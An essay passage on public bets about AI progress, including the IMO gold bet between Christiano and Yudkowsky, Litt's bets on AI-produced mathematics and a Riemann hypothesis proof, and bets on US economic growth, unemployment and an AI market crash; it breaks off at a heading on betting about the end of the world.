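Yudkowsky and Christiano both work on preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, but they have long disagreed about how suddenly it will arrive. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, in which AI speeds up the economy for years before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thinks it could go from fairly useful to overwhelmingly powerful with little warning. In late 2021 they and Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines, debated this at length in writing, and part of the transcript concerns what they could bet on.

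Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022 that he and Yudkowsky had found no clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days". Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't really expect those either. He was willing to bet on very fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet early only if the world was about to end, so he would have little time to use the winnings. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction.

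The olympiad came up because of the IMO Grand Challenge, which asks for an AI that can win gold under contest conditions. Metaculus forecasters gave AI about an 8% chance of doing so by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano started at 4%, then read ten past exams and realized he had been overconfident. He thought a very good theorem-proving program might win gold on two of them and would have some chance on four more.

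Christiano had also underestimated how often four correct answers out of six are enough for gold, so he raised his figure to 8% for a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. He kept 4% for solving the hardest problem at one of them. A rule based on the problems' subjects would determine which one counted as hardest, usually the sixth. Yudkowsky made no separate prediction about the hardest problem. After they exchanged emails, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" as exactly 16%.

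Christiano later gave two reasons why his first guesses were so far off. The first was that people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are, and he had competed at the olympiad himself. The second was that Yudkowsky had chosen the claim he most disagreed with. Someone who makes dozens of quick estimates in a long conversation will get a few badly wrong, and an opponent looking for a bet will pick one of those. Such a bet fairly tests that one estimate, but it is a poor sample of the person's judgement.

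Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky get one "bit" of credit if an AI won gold, because Yudkowsky had given that twice the probability Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% probability he gave that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%. He first suggested that anyone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold. A reader objected that this was far too much for a question neither man had studied carefully. Christiano agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

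A $500 bet between azsantosk and Michael Vassar on nearly the same milestone followed in May 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed to settle any dispute (azsantosk, 2023, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*). The two bettors dropped the matching Metaculus question's requirement that the AI be open-source. Yudkowsky had objected to the same requirement in the Grand Challenge because it would have made the result depend on whether a company chose to publish its model.

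### What would count as gold

The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano began as a few sentences in a chat and was still vague in the summer of 2025. Shortly before that year's contest, Christiano wrote detailed rules in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15 had solved enough of the 2025 problems for a gold medal. Each solution had to be completely correct, and the AI had to finish each day's three problems within four and a half hours, like the students. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

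Under the rules, a company could not make 100 separate attempts and report the best one. But it could split its computing among 100 approaches during a single attempt, as long as the system chose the final answer automatically. If several companies tried, one success was enough. People could translate a problem into a formal language for the AI, but not in a way that would have helped a human contestant.

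They had never quite agreed on the deadline, though in the end they did not need to. Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI that existed before the contest. Under Yudkowsky's deadline, a company could have built a system in the autumn and tested it on the July problems. Christiano said he would have given that version about 10%. He wrote that he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on such a result, but would not think it crazy.

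### The results of July 2025

On July 12, Manifold's traders put the chance of gold at 45%. Their estimate had reached 85% around the start of the year, but it fell as the contest approached without a convincing demonstration.

OpenAI announced on July 19 that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the model worked without tools or internet access, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limits. Three former medalists graded every proof and had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind announced two days later that its Gemini Deep Think system had also scored 35, and Simon Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that it had solved the same five problems. The olympiad's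 own graders marked Google's proofs, so Christiano did not have to rely on a company's assessment of its own model.

Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won olympiad gold as a boy, warned against reading too much into such scores. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes his analogy of a team leader who gives students several days for each problem, rewrites the questions, offers hints, lets them work together or submits only the best of six answers. He said students who might otherwise not win bronze could then reach gold. He would not comment on results from companies that hadn't disclosed their method before the contest.

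Christiano's rules had covered several of these changes, including extra time and helpful rewording, but not hints. Google had put some general advice on olympiad problems into the system's instructions and given it access to good solutions to other problems. That seems acceptable, because students also prepare for months with old problems and a coach. Tao's warning matters more for comparing one AI with another than for deciding this bet.

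According to a reader of the 2022 post, Christiano confirmed that an AI had met the condition, and Manifold settled its market in favor of gold. A later copy of Manifold's page lists the settlement date as December 9, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate concession in July. Neither man seems to have written at length about what the result showed. The best guide to Christiano's view is therefore what he had promised in 2022 and his comment just before the contest that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

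Christiano lost on the gold medal but was right about the hardest problem, the sixth, which neither system solved. It was in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and he had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve difficult problems of this kind, where no standard method applies. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, said its model knew that it had no correct solution. In 2022 Christiano had said that a gold without the hardest problem would change his mind less than a fuller success would, but in the same direction.

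### Why the gold medal was a weak test

Christiano had also written that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

If his overall probability of a gold was 8%, these figures imply that he gave it about 13% if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and about 6% if it wasn't. Because he thought a gold was about twice as likely in the first case, one would have raised his probability of transformative AI considerably. If there was no gold, as he thought most likely, his probability would have fallen only from 25% to about 24%.

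The same was true of the comparison between the two men. Yudkowsky gave a gold by 2025 a higher probability mainly because he thinks the future is hard to predict and spreads his probabilities widely, not because his theory required it. An event that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25% would have been a much better test, but he expected such an event to be very hard to find. Christiano was uneasy about this too, and would have liked Yudkowsky to be the one making the bolder prediction.

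Others were more optimistic than either of them. Soon after Christiano's post in 2022, a trader found Manifold's price at 58% and bet it down to 40%. One reader gave 30%, and another guessed that most people working in deep learning, the technology behind current AI, would go higher than 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast beat Christiano's, but a forecast that matched the market would have beaten both.

The exam's difficulty also mattered a good deal. In 2022 a former medalist who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that a program with special methods for geometry and equations might have scored 35 on the 2015 exam without being able to solve any of the hard combinatorics problems. Christiano knew that an easy year could produce a gold, and AI had four contests in which to win one.

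The 2025 exam favored the AI systems because its third problem was unusually easy. More than 15% of the students solved it, the highest share for any third problem in ten years. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had done. If the third problem had been slightly harder, both companies might have missed gold with the same models, in which case Christiano would have won.

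The result is even less informative about sudden progress. Google's system for the 2024 contest had scored 28 points, using much more time, so in a year AI systems had come to solve one more problem and work much faster. That looks like fast, fairly steady progress. Christiano had warned in 2022 that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous, because olympiad scores had no trend to extend and few people had invested in theorem proving. He thought a gold would favor sudden takeoff mainly because it would show that a determined engineering effort can suddenly improve a neglected field. But OpenAI said it had used general methods with little work specific to the olympiad, so its result supports that idea less than a result from a special project would have.

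The larger surprise was how soon AI won gold. According to a tally in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the median forecast in July 2021 put the first gold in 2043. The median moved to 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. Wei had predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

### Litt and Besiroglu on research papers

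In March 2025 Litt and Besiroglu bet on whether AI could do mathematical research. Research takes months or years, while an olympiad contestant has an average of an hour and a half for each problem, and researchers don't know beforehand whether they can solve a problem.

*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. In March 2030, the best AI models must be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the 2025 issues of *Annals of Mathematics*, which many mathematicians regard as the best journal in their field. The AI must do the research on its own, without detailed mathematical guidance. It may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper, not adjusted for inflation. Litt decides who has won.

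Litt explained in the comments that $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce such a paper. The bet was meant to test whether AI would be better than the best mathematicians at research, so one lucky paper would not be enough. He would, however, expect Besiroglu to win if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis without help. He also said he would lean toward Besiroglu in unclear cases, such as an AI that was brilliant in some parts of number theory and useless in others. This is generous of a judge who stands to lose money, and it removes much of the worry about letting one side decide.

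Litt gave Besiroglu odds of 3:1, so Litt needed AI's chance of success to be 25% or less to break even. Traders on Manifold put that chance at 63% in October 2025, 56% in December and 63% again in April 2026. At 63%, Litt would lose on average about $1.52 for every dollar Besiroglu staked.

Litt's view changed gradually. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote after the olympiad that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He listed several obstacles to research by AI, including the need for long-term planning, the need for consistency over long pieces of work, and the lack of a clear signal of success to train on. He gave two of his own papers as examples, one that solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017 and another that filled 94 dense pages. But he thought AI was fairly likely to overcome many or all of these obstacles during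 his career.

In a later interview, Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt: AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt said the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as an easy or middling olympiad problem, and were open mainly because few people had tried them. Then, in early 2026, AI systems at least partly solved as many as eight of the ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof test. Litt said capabilities were clearly improving very fast, and the test prompted him to write an essay on the future of mathematics.

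In a February 2026 statement reproduced on Marginal Revolution, he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet because he had slowly shortened his timelines over the previous year. Such an admission is unusual four years before the deadline, and it is more informative than the bet alone. The odds showed only that he had put the chance that AI would succeed below 25% in March 2025, while the statement implies that he put it above 50% eleven months later.

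### The October release and the terms of the bet

The evidence for Besiroglu became much stronger on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by one unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The newsletter thezvi (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that each solution it found took an average of three hours of computing. In most cases, OpenAI used a single prompt to tell the model to solve the problem even if it was open. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had computer-checked proofs.

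By one count, 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics were solved. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The theoretical computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for many years.

Litt's terms require autonomy, low cost, and quality in number theory. Most of the manuscripts seem to meet the autonomy condition, since a prompt that merely tells the model to solve the problem is not detailed guidance. But the evidence for this comes from OpenAI, and a trader on Manifold had worried months earlier that a company might claim such a result while people did much of the work in the background. Litt can't yet give the model problems of his own choosing because it is unreleased.

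The cost depends on whether failed attempts count. Another trader had asked about this and thought the $100,000 should cover the average cost of one good paper, including failed attempts. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each of the 372 groups. The budget would then be enough if an hour cost less than about $3,100. If only a tenth of the groups reached the standard of the *Annals*, the limit would be about $310 an hour. Failed attempts may also have taken longer than successful ones.

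Two months before the release, Collas (2026) wrote in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI was already solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. Litt's cost condition therefore seems likely to cause less trouble than the others, though this figure for one successful solution may again leave out the cost of failed attempts.

The quality of the number theory is the main thing left for Litt to judge. The most celebrated result in the release was in number theory, a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis. One mathematician said it would have earned a human a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, and the bet requires only papers as good as those in the *Annals*, which is a much lower standard. The result was one of the few that took more than one prompt, but the terms allow some guidance as long as it isn't detailed.

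Litt does not seem to have formally conceded, although models in March 2030 will presumably be able to do whatever the best models can do now. He could reasonably wait until a model is available for him to test. I think Besiroglu would win if Litt judged the bet today by his own rule for unclear cases.

One trader had argued that success would imply that AI was rapidly improving itself. The trader reasoned that the *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so AI could match its output for $4 million, and that companies would spend far more than that on having AI do AI research. This assumes that a system good at proving theorems will be about as good at designing AI. The October release does not show that, because a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment, while researchers often have to train a model to test an idea for improving it.

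### Schwartz and Litt on the Riemann hypothesis

In Litt's other bet, made on December 21, 2024, Matt Schwartz bet him $200 at even odds that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by the end of 2026. As thezvi describes it, a proof by either a human or an AI would count.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) and is closely related to the prime numbers. The hypothesis says that, apart from some zeros that are easy to find, the function is zero only where the real part is exactly ½. If this is true, the primes are spread out about as evenly as they can be, and mathematicians can estimate how many there are below a given number with very little error. The October result was a weaker version, which showed that there are no zeros in a strip of fixed width. Earlier methods could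 exclude zeros only from a region that keeps narrowing.

To take even odds, Schwartz had to believe that a proof within two years was more likely than not. Few people would have agreed. In March 2025 Litt joked about someone who thinks AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but Apple won't have a Siri based on a language model until 2027.

On November 20, 2026, with 41 days left in the bet, Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, the AI model made by his employer, Anthropic, which meant Schwartz had won. Mowshowitz, the newsletter's author, gave Schwartz credit but thought Litt had been unlucky, because he had almost won despite astonishingly fast progress. Mowshowitz also thought even odds should have been very easy to hedge.

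Even odds were poor for Schwartz, and excellent for Litt if he thought a proof was unlikely. If the chance of a proof in December 2024 was 10%, Litt's expected gain was 0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $200 = $160. Litt lost, but the odds still look good for him, because one proof does not show that the chance was ever close to 50%.

Litt could have hedged by betting a little elsewhere, at much longer odds, that a proof would appear. If a market had sold contracts for *c* dollars each that paid $1 for a proof by the end of 2026, he could have bought 400 of them for 400*c* dollars. Without a proof, he would have won $200 from Schwartz and lost the cost of the contracts. With one, he would have lost $200 to Schwartz and received $400 from the contracts. Either way, his profit would have been 200 − 400*c* dollars. At a price of 5 cents, he would have spent $20 and been certain of making $180.

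This works only if a real-money market offered that contract and someone was willing to sell 400 of them. Metaculus and Manifold would not have helped, because neither uses real money. Even with a suitable market, Litt may have had no reason to hedge. If he thought the chance was 1%, he would have expected the $20 to return only $4 on average, a poor deal for someone who can afford to lose $200. A full hedge would also have made his profit the same whether he was right or wrong, which defeats much of the purpose of a public bet.

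### What the computer check establishes

Understanding AI reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. This is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted all of it.

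A checker starts from the basic axioms of mathematics and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. It works mechanically, and its accuracy doesn't decline over millions of lines. *Understanding AI* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. As in Marcus and Brundage's proof task, someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, but here the statement is only a few lines long.

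This mattered nearly as much to the bet as the proof did. Referees might have needed years to check an argument of this length, and the deadline would have passed before they finished. Alessandro Maria Masullo's proof, written without AI, was in roughly that position. He had shared a draft of over 900 pages with other mathematicians months before. The Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced it within hours of Alpöge's proof, but Masullo himself said the draft was far from ready and had a number of problems. If Masullo had finished first, Schwartz could have won without any help from AI, so his win is not quite the same as a correct forecast about AI.

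The check cannot show who contributed which ideas. The main evidence for that is a letter by Alpöge, quoted in the newsletter. He began from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov for a related statement about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Mathematicians had proved that version long ago. Stepanov's method counts points by constructing a function that is zero many times over at each of them. The function can have only a limited number of zeros in total, which limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero many times over, and Alpöge compares the difficulty to differentiating a whole number.

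He writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a much simpler problem, and that he guided the work to a setting where something similar might succeed. This involved theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude then suggested using a long chain of them in place of the repeated zeros. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain would have about √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand. Alpöge says there were tens of contributions of this kind and that Claude was far ahead of him near the end. His timeline runs from OpenAI's announcement of October 6 to a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis on November 16.

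On this account, an expert chose the direction and the AI did much of the hardest work. That was enough for Schwartz, whose bet required only a proof. It would not meet the exception in Litt's bet with Besiroglu, which requires an AI to prove the hypothesis on its own. For the same reason, it may not be the discovery "with little or no human involvement" that Brundage needs. Alpöge's employer benefits from an account that gives Claude a large share of the credit, but he also describes his own part in some detail. Other mathematicians may be able to test his account if he publishes the full record of the work.

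### What forecasters expected

The Riemann proof followed six months of major results in mathematics. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a well-known problem of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It was one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes.

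Even after most of this, almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A proof in the 2040s |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, people with very good records | Before the proof | 10% chance of any further Millennium problem being solved in 2026 |
| Terence Tao | 35 days before the proof | Beyond current AI, "maybe 2050" |
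| Metaculus | Just before the proof | A proof in 2035 |
| Claude | Asked about a 40-day period | 0.05% |

Many Metaculus users leave old estimates in place, so an up-to-date median would probably have been earlier than 2035, though Mowshowitz, who makes this point, doubts that it would have been anywhere near 2026. The superforecasters' 10% also covered several other problems, so their figure for the Riemann hypothesis alone must have been lower. Tao's 2050 is more striking because he spoke after the October release. He had explained in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because they expect it to require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing types. Even if he was right about what it required, he may have been wrong about whether AI could help supply it.

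Claude called any probability above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. After its mistake, it noted that it should have treated the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask about a sudden proof within 40 days unless something has happened. A bettor has the same reason for caution when somebody offers a surprising bet at generous odds.

A comic story posted on July 20 by someone called Myk gave almost the exact date. In it, AI solves the Riemann hypothesis on November 21, the day the independent mathematicians confirmed the proof, and overturns Gödel's theorem the following February. Thousands of people write stories and predictions about AI, so a few will get a date right by chance.

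The proof changed the odds on another famous problem, P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly find the answer to every problem whose answer it can quickly check. Within about a week, the odds on real-money markets that somebody would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the rise an overreaction. Traders were giving a 16% chance of a verified solution by the end of 2026, then 37 days away, which he also thought too high.

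Yudkowsky saw the proof as a warning about AI in general. He wrote that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including the design of better AI. *Understanding AI* calls this possible but also describes a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggles to plan a wedding. Neither of Litt's bets can show which view is right, because both are only about mathematics.

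## What do bets on economic growth and human survival test?

Some people have bet on how AI will affect the world instead of what it can do in a test, because an achievement such as proving the Riemann hypothesis does not directly make anyone richer or put anyone out of work. Their bets concern US economic growth, unemployment, AI companies' revenue and whether humans will still be alive in 2030.

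### From ability to effects

Two people who agree about how capable AI will become can still bet against each other on its effects, because they may disagree about how quickly people will put it to use. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander, who won the bet on images, forecasts capability and adoption separately. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25% chance that it is shorter than three years and 50% that it is shorter than ten.

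He bases his ten-year figure on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster. The gap could be much shorter if AI can do the work of installing itself, for which companies once had to hire IT departments and security experts. He thinks it could also be longer, mainly because of regulation.

If the two forecasts are independent, Alexander's numbers imply about a 6% chance of AGI by 2027 followed by a gap of under three years. Someone could share his AGI dates but expect a gap of 30 years, and reasonably bet against him on the economy.

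Things other than AI, such as a war or a pandemic, can also change GDP and unemployment a lot, and the figures don't show what caused the change.

### The group bet on growth

On August 14, 2026, Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, proposed a bet on X about explosive growth. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, suggested terms the same day, and others joined in. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the agreed terms. The side predicting faster growth wins if US real GDP per head rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033.

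The group bet consists of three separate bets between pairs of people:

| Faster side | Stake | Slower side | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$60,000** | **Total** | **$240,000** |

The break-even probability is 60/300, or 20%, so presumably the side betting on faster growth thinks the chance of such growth is above 20% and the other side thinks it is below.

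Moll asked for the rule about the previous peak. Without it, the faster side could win because the economy had collapsed and then recovered. The rule compares each quarter with the highest figure recorded up to a year earlier, instead of just the figure for the same quarter of the previous year. Suppose that GDP per head reaches $80,000 in early 2030, falls for a year and then recovers:

| First quarter of | GDP per head | Change from a year earlier | Change from previous peak | Faster side wins? |
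|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $80,000 | | | |
| 2031 | $68,000 | −15% | −15% | No |
| 2032 | $81,600 | +20% | +2% | No |
| 2033 | $95,000 | +16% | +16% | Yes |

The 20% rise in 2032 does not qualify because nearly all of it makes up for the recession. To qualify, GDP per head would have had to reach $92,000, 15% above the old peak. By 2033 the economy has already recovered, so that year's rise counts in full.

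MacAskill proposed another clause, under which only humans count as population. Without it, if AI doubled the country's output and official statistics began to count one AI system for every person, GDP per head would not change, and the side betting on faster growth would lose even though output had doubled. This may seem unlikely before 2034, but if it never happens, the clause would not disadvantage the side betting on slower growth.

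The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which publishes three estimates for each quarter. The bet normally ends as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter, but if the rise is between 14.5% and 15.5%, both sides wait for the third estimate. A first estimate of 15.8% would win the bet at once, even if the Bureau later cut it to 14.8%, but a first estimate of 15.2% would not. A neutral arbiter decides only if the Bureau abandons the series or the result is in dispute.

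The threshold is very high. At roughly the long-run US average of 2% a year, GDP per head takes seven years to rise 15%. Total output last grew this fast during the Second World War, rising 18.9% in 1942. If GDP per head grew 14% a year from the end of 2026, Americans would on average be two and a half times as rich by the end of 2033, and MacAskill would still lose. A loss for him would therefore be much weaker evidence about whether AI had greatly changed the economy than a win would be. Even a win wouldn't prove it, because the terms don't require AI to be the cause, and growth from another wartime mobilization could qualify.

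The 20% is also an inexact guide to what Albanie and Ho believe, because money may be worth less to them in a world that has suddenly become much richer. Suppose a dollar would be worth half as much to them in that world. Albanie then risks $25,000 to win the equivalent of $50,000, so he needs a 33% chance of winning. Ho would also break even at 33%, because losing would hurt him less. Both could accept these odds even if they thought the chance was 30%, though Albanie would be making a mistake because he needs 33%.

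MacAskill's case is different because his winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, so their value would depend on how much such a charity could still do. The five men have not put up any money in advance. They will adjust the payments for inflation and are relying on one another's reputations to ensure payment.

### deBoer's offer to Alexander

In February 2026 Freddie deBoer, a writer and former academic, offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not seriously disrupt the US economy by February 14, 2029. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, deBoer complains that journalists accept wild predictions about AI without evidence. He says he will take extreme claims seriously only when people can show him what AI is doing now. He chose economic statistics because he thought they were fairly objective, and that people could keep changing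 the meaning of terms like AGI.

deBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held, which Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* quotes in full:

| Area | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Labor market | Unemployment at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 in the labor force; no occupational category loses half its jobs |
| Growth | Real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026; productivity growth of at most 8% in any year and 20% over the three years |
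| Prices and markets | The S&P 500 between 60% below and 225% above its starting level; average inflation between −2% and 18% a year |
| Companies | A median Fortune 500 profit margin of 2–35%; the five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| Knowledge workers | Employment in professional and business services down by at most 35%; combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers down by at most 45%; the median real wage in computer and mathematical jobs down by at most 60%; a college wage premium of at least 30% |
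| Inequality | A Gini coefficient (0 means equal incomes, 1 means one person has everything) below 0.60; the top 1% with under 35% of income; the top 0.1% with under 30% of wealth; median household income down by at most 40% relative to the mean |

Alexander did not accept. He proposed ten years instead of three, and the two had not agreed by February 18, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). There seems to be no public record of a later agreement. The TBPN Digest account warrants some caution because it summarizes an interview with deBoer only. It also dates a 15% unemployment rate to the 2008 financial crisis, but unemployment came close to that rate in the 2020 pandemic, not in 2008.

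deBoer took the reply as an example of making a bold claim and retreating to a safer one under challenge. The accusation is fair against anyone who says that half of all jobs will disappear within a couple of years and then won't bet on 18% unemployment in three. It is less fair to Alexander. He did help to write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people within a few years. But by the forecasts he published in June, AI probably won't be able to do most knowledge work by 2029, let alone be doing it. He could consistently expect deBoer to win over three years and lose over ten.

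The economist Arnold Kling takes a similar view in *AI and the Economy*, giving deBoer about a 60% chance of winning but expecting many or all of his limits to be breached within six or eight years. He also thinks deBoer may have been rash to include the condition on occupational categories, since a small occupation could easily shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Traders on Manifold argued about whether "category" meant a broad group or a single occupation. One pointed out that interpreters and translators have their own occupational code and are already very vulnerable to AI.

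Traders put deBoer's overall chance at 61%. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* asks about each condition separately, and traders gave these five some of the lowest chances of holding:

- No occupational category loses half its jobs: 71%
- Productivity growth stays within the limits: 78%
- The top 1% receives less than 35% of income: 85%
- Combined employment in the five professions falls by at most 45%: 85%
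- GDP stays within its range: 86%

If these five conditions were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 34%, before counting the other twelve. The 61% makes sense only if the conditions tend to fail together. Traders seem to have imagined two main possibilities, a fairly normal economy in which nearly all the conditions hold and a transformed one in which many fail at once. The comparison is rough because these are play-money prices from different times.

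Most of the other limits are very loose. One trader complained, rightly I think, that deBoer could win after enormous changes to the economy, yet lose because a single occupation had shrunk. Real GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years without breaking the GDP condition, although productivity would probably break its own limit first. According to the TBPN Digest summary, productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, so even the 8% limit allows that rate to nearly triple in a single year.

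In a comment below Kling's post, someone who appears to be deBoer explains why he made the limits so wide. He found it hard to set any that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't break, and unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier. Because he had to be right on all 17 conditions, each one added another way for such a disaster to make him lose. Nobody could check every condition on the day of the deadline, because the government takes a year or more to publish some inequality statistics.

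Vasco Grilo and David Manheim managed to agree on a much simpler bet in May 2025. Manheim, a superforecaster, thought US unemployment would probably average over 6% in 2027, partly because of automation, while Grilo expected about 4%. Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause Manheim chooses if the monthly rate averages more than 8% that year, and otherwise Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause Grilo chooses (Grilo 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*). Manheim therefore breaks even if the chance of exceeding 8% is 33%. A deep recession not caused by AI could win him the bet, but a spike of a month or two probably could not, because the rate is averaged over the year.

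### A bet on an AI market crash

The bet between Grilo and Manheim grew out of a discussion of an earlier one. In the spring of 2025 Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, bet Remmelt Ellen, an organizer in AI safety, that the AI market would not crash by the end of 2026. Both men expected AI to improve gradually, but they disagreed about whether AI companies could keep paying for it. They were therefore not betting on how capable AI would become.

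*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* sets out a bet in which Abramovitch pays Ellen $25,000 if there is a crash and Ellen pays Abramovitch $5,000 if there isn't. Ellen breaks even if his chance of winning is 16.7%. He first put that chance at about 25%, which gave him an expected gain of $2,500. He later lowered it to 12.5%, which gave him an expected loss of $1,250, but said he would keep to the bet. Abramovitch put Ellen's chance of winning at about 4%.

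At least two of three things had to happen for the market to count as having crashed:

| Criterion | Figures since | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion | $13.1 billion in 2025, and at least $3.3 billion in the first two months of 2026 | No, and now impossible |
| Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million | At least $1 billion in 2025, and at least $1.5 billion in the first two months of 2026 | No, and now impossible |
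| Nvidia's data-center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026 | More than $35 billion in every quarter of 2025 | Not in 2025, and not enough on its own |

In early 2026, a commenter on another copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* worked out the OpenAI and Anthropic figures from press reports and company statements. Where they had only an annual rate, they used the lowest plausible one. They concluded that Abramovitch would win even if Nvidia missed its target, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already passed theirs. Abramovitch agreed and said he had asked Ellen for payment. There seems to be no public record of whether Ellen has paid.

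Abramovitch clearly won, but the result is little evidence for or against Ellen's main prediction. Ellen thought a crash was likely by 2029 and would probably come on the investment side, while customers kept paying for subscriptions. The bet's criteria measured revenue, and only up to 2026. A reader asked how Ellen's scenario could possibly meet those criteria.

Ellen had first suggested measures of investment. They discussed the number of venture capital deals in AI, Anthropic's valuation and the share of AI companies among startups backed by the investor Y Combinator. Abramovitch didn't want a measure that interest rates, tariffs or one huge investment in a company like SpaceX could distort. Ellen worried that Anthropic would avoid selling shares at a lower price for as long as it could, much as homeowners refuse to sell in a bad market. He accepted revenue as a compromise, partly because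 he was asking for long odds.

He also saw the bet as a hedge. If the market crashed, he planned to give his winnings to someone who would organize communities against the weakened AI companies. The money would have arrived when he thought it could do the most good, so he had a reason to take the bet even at slightly unfavorable odds.

### Betting on the end of the world

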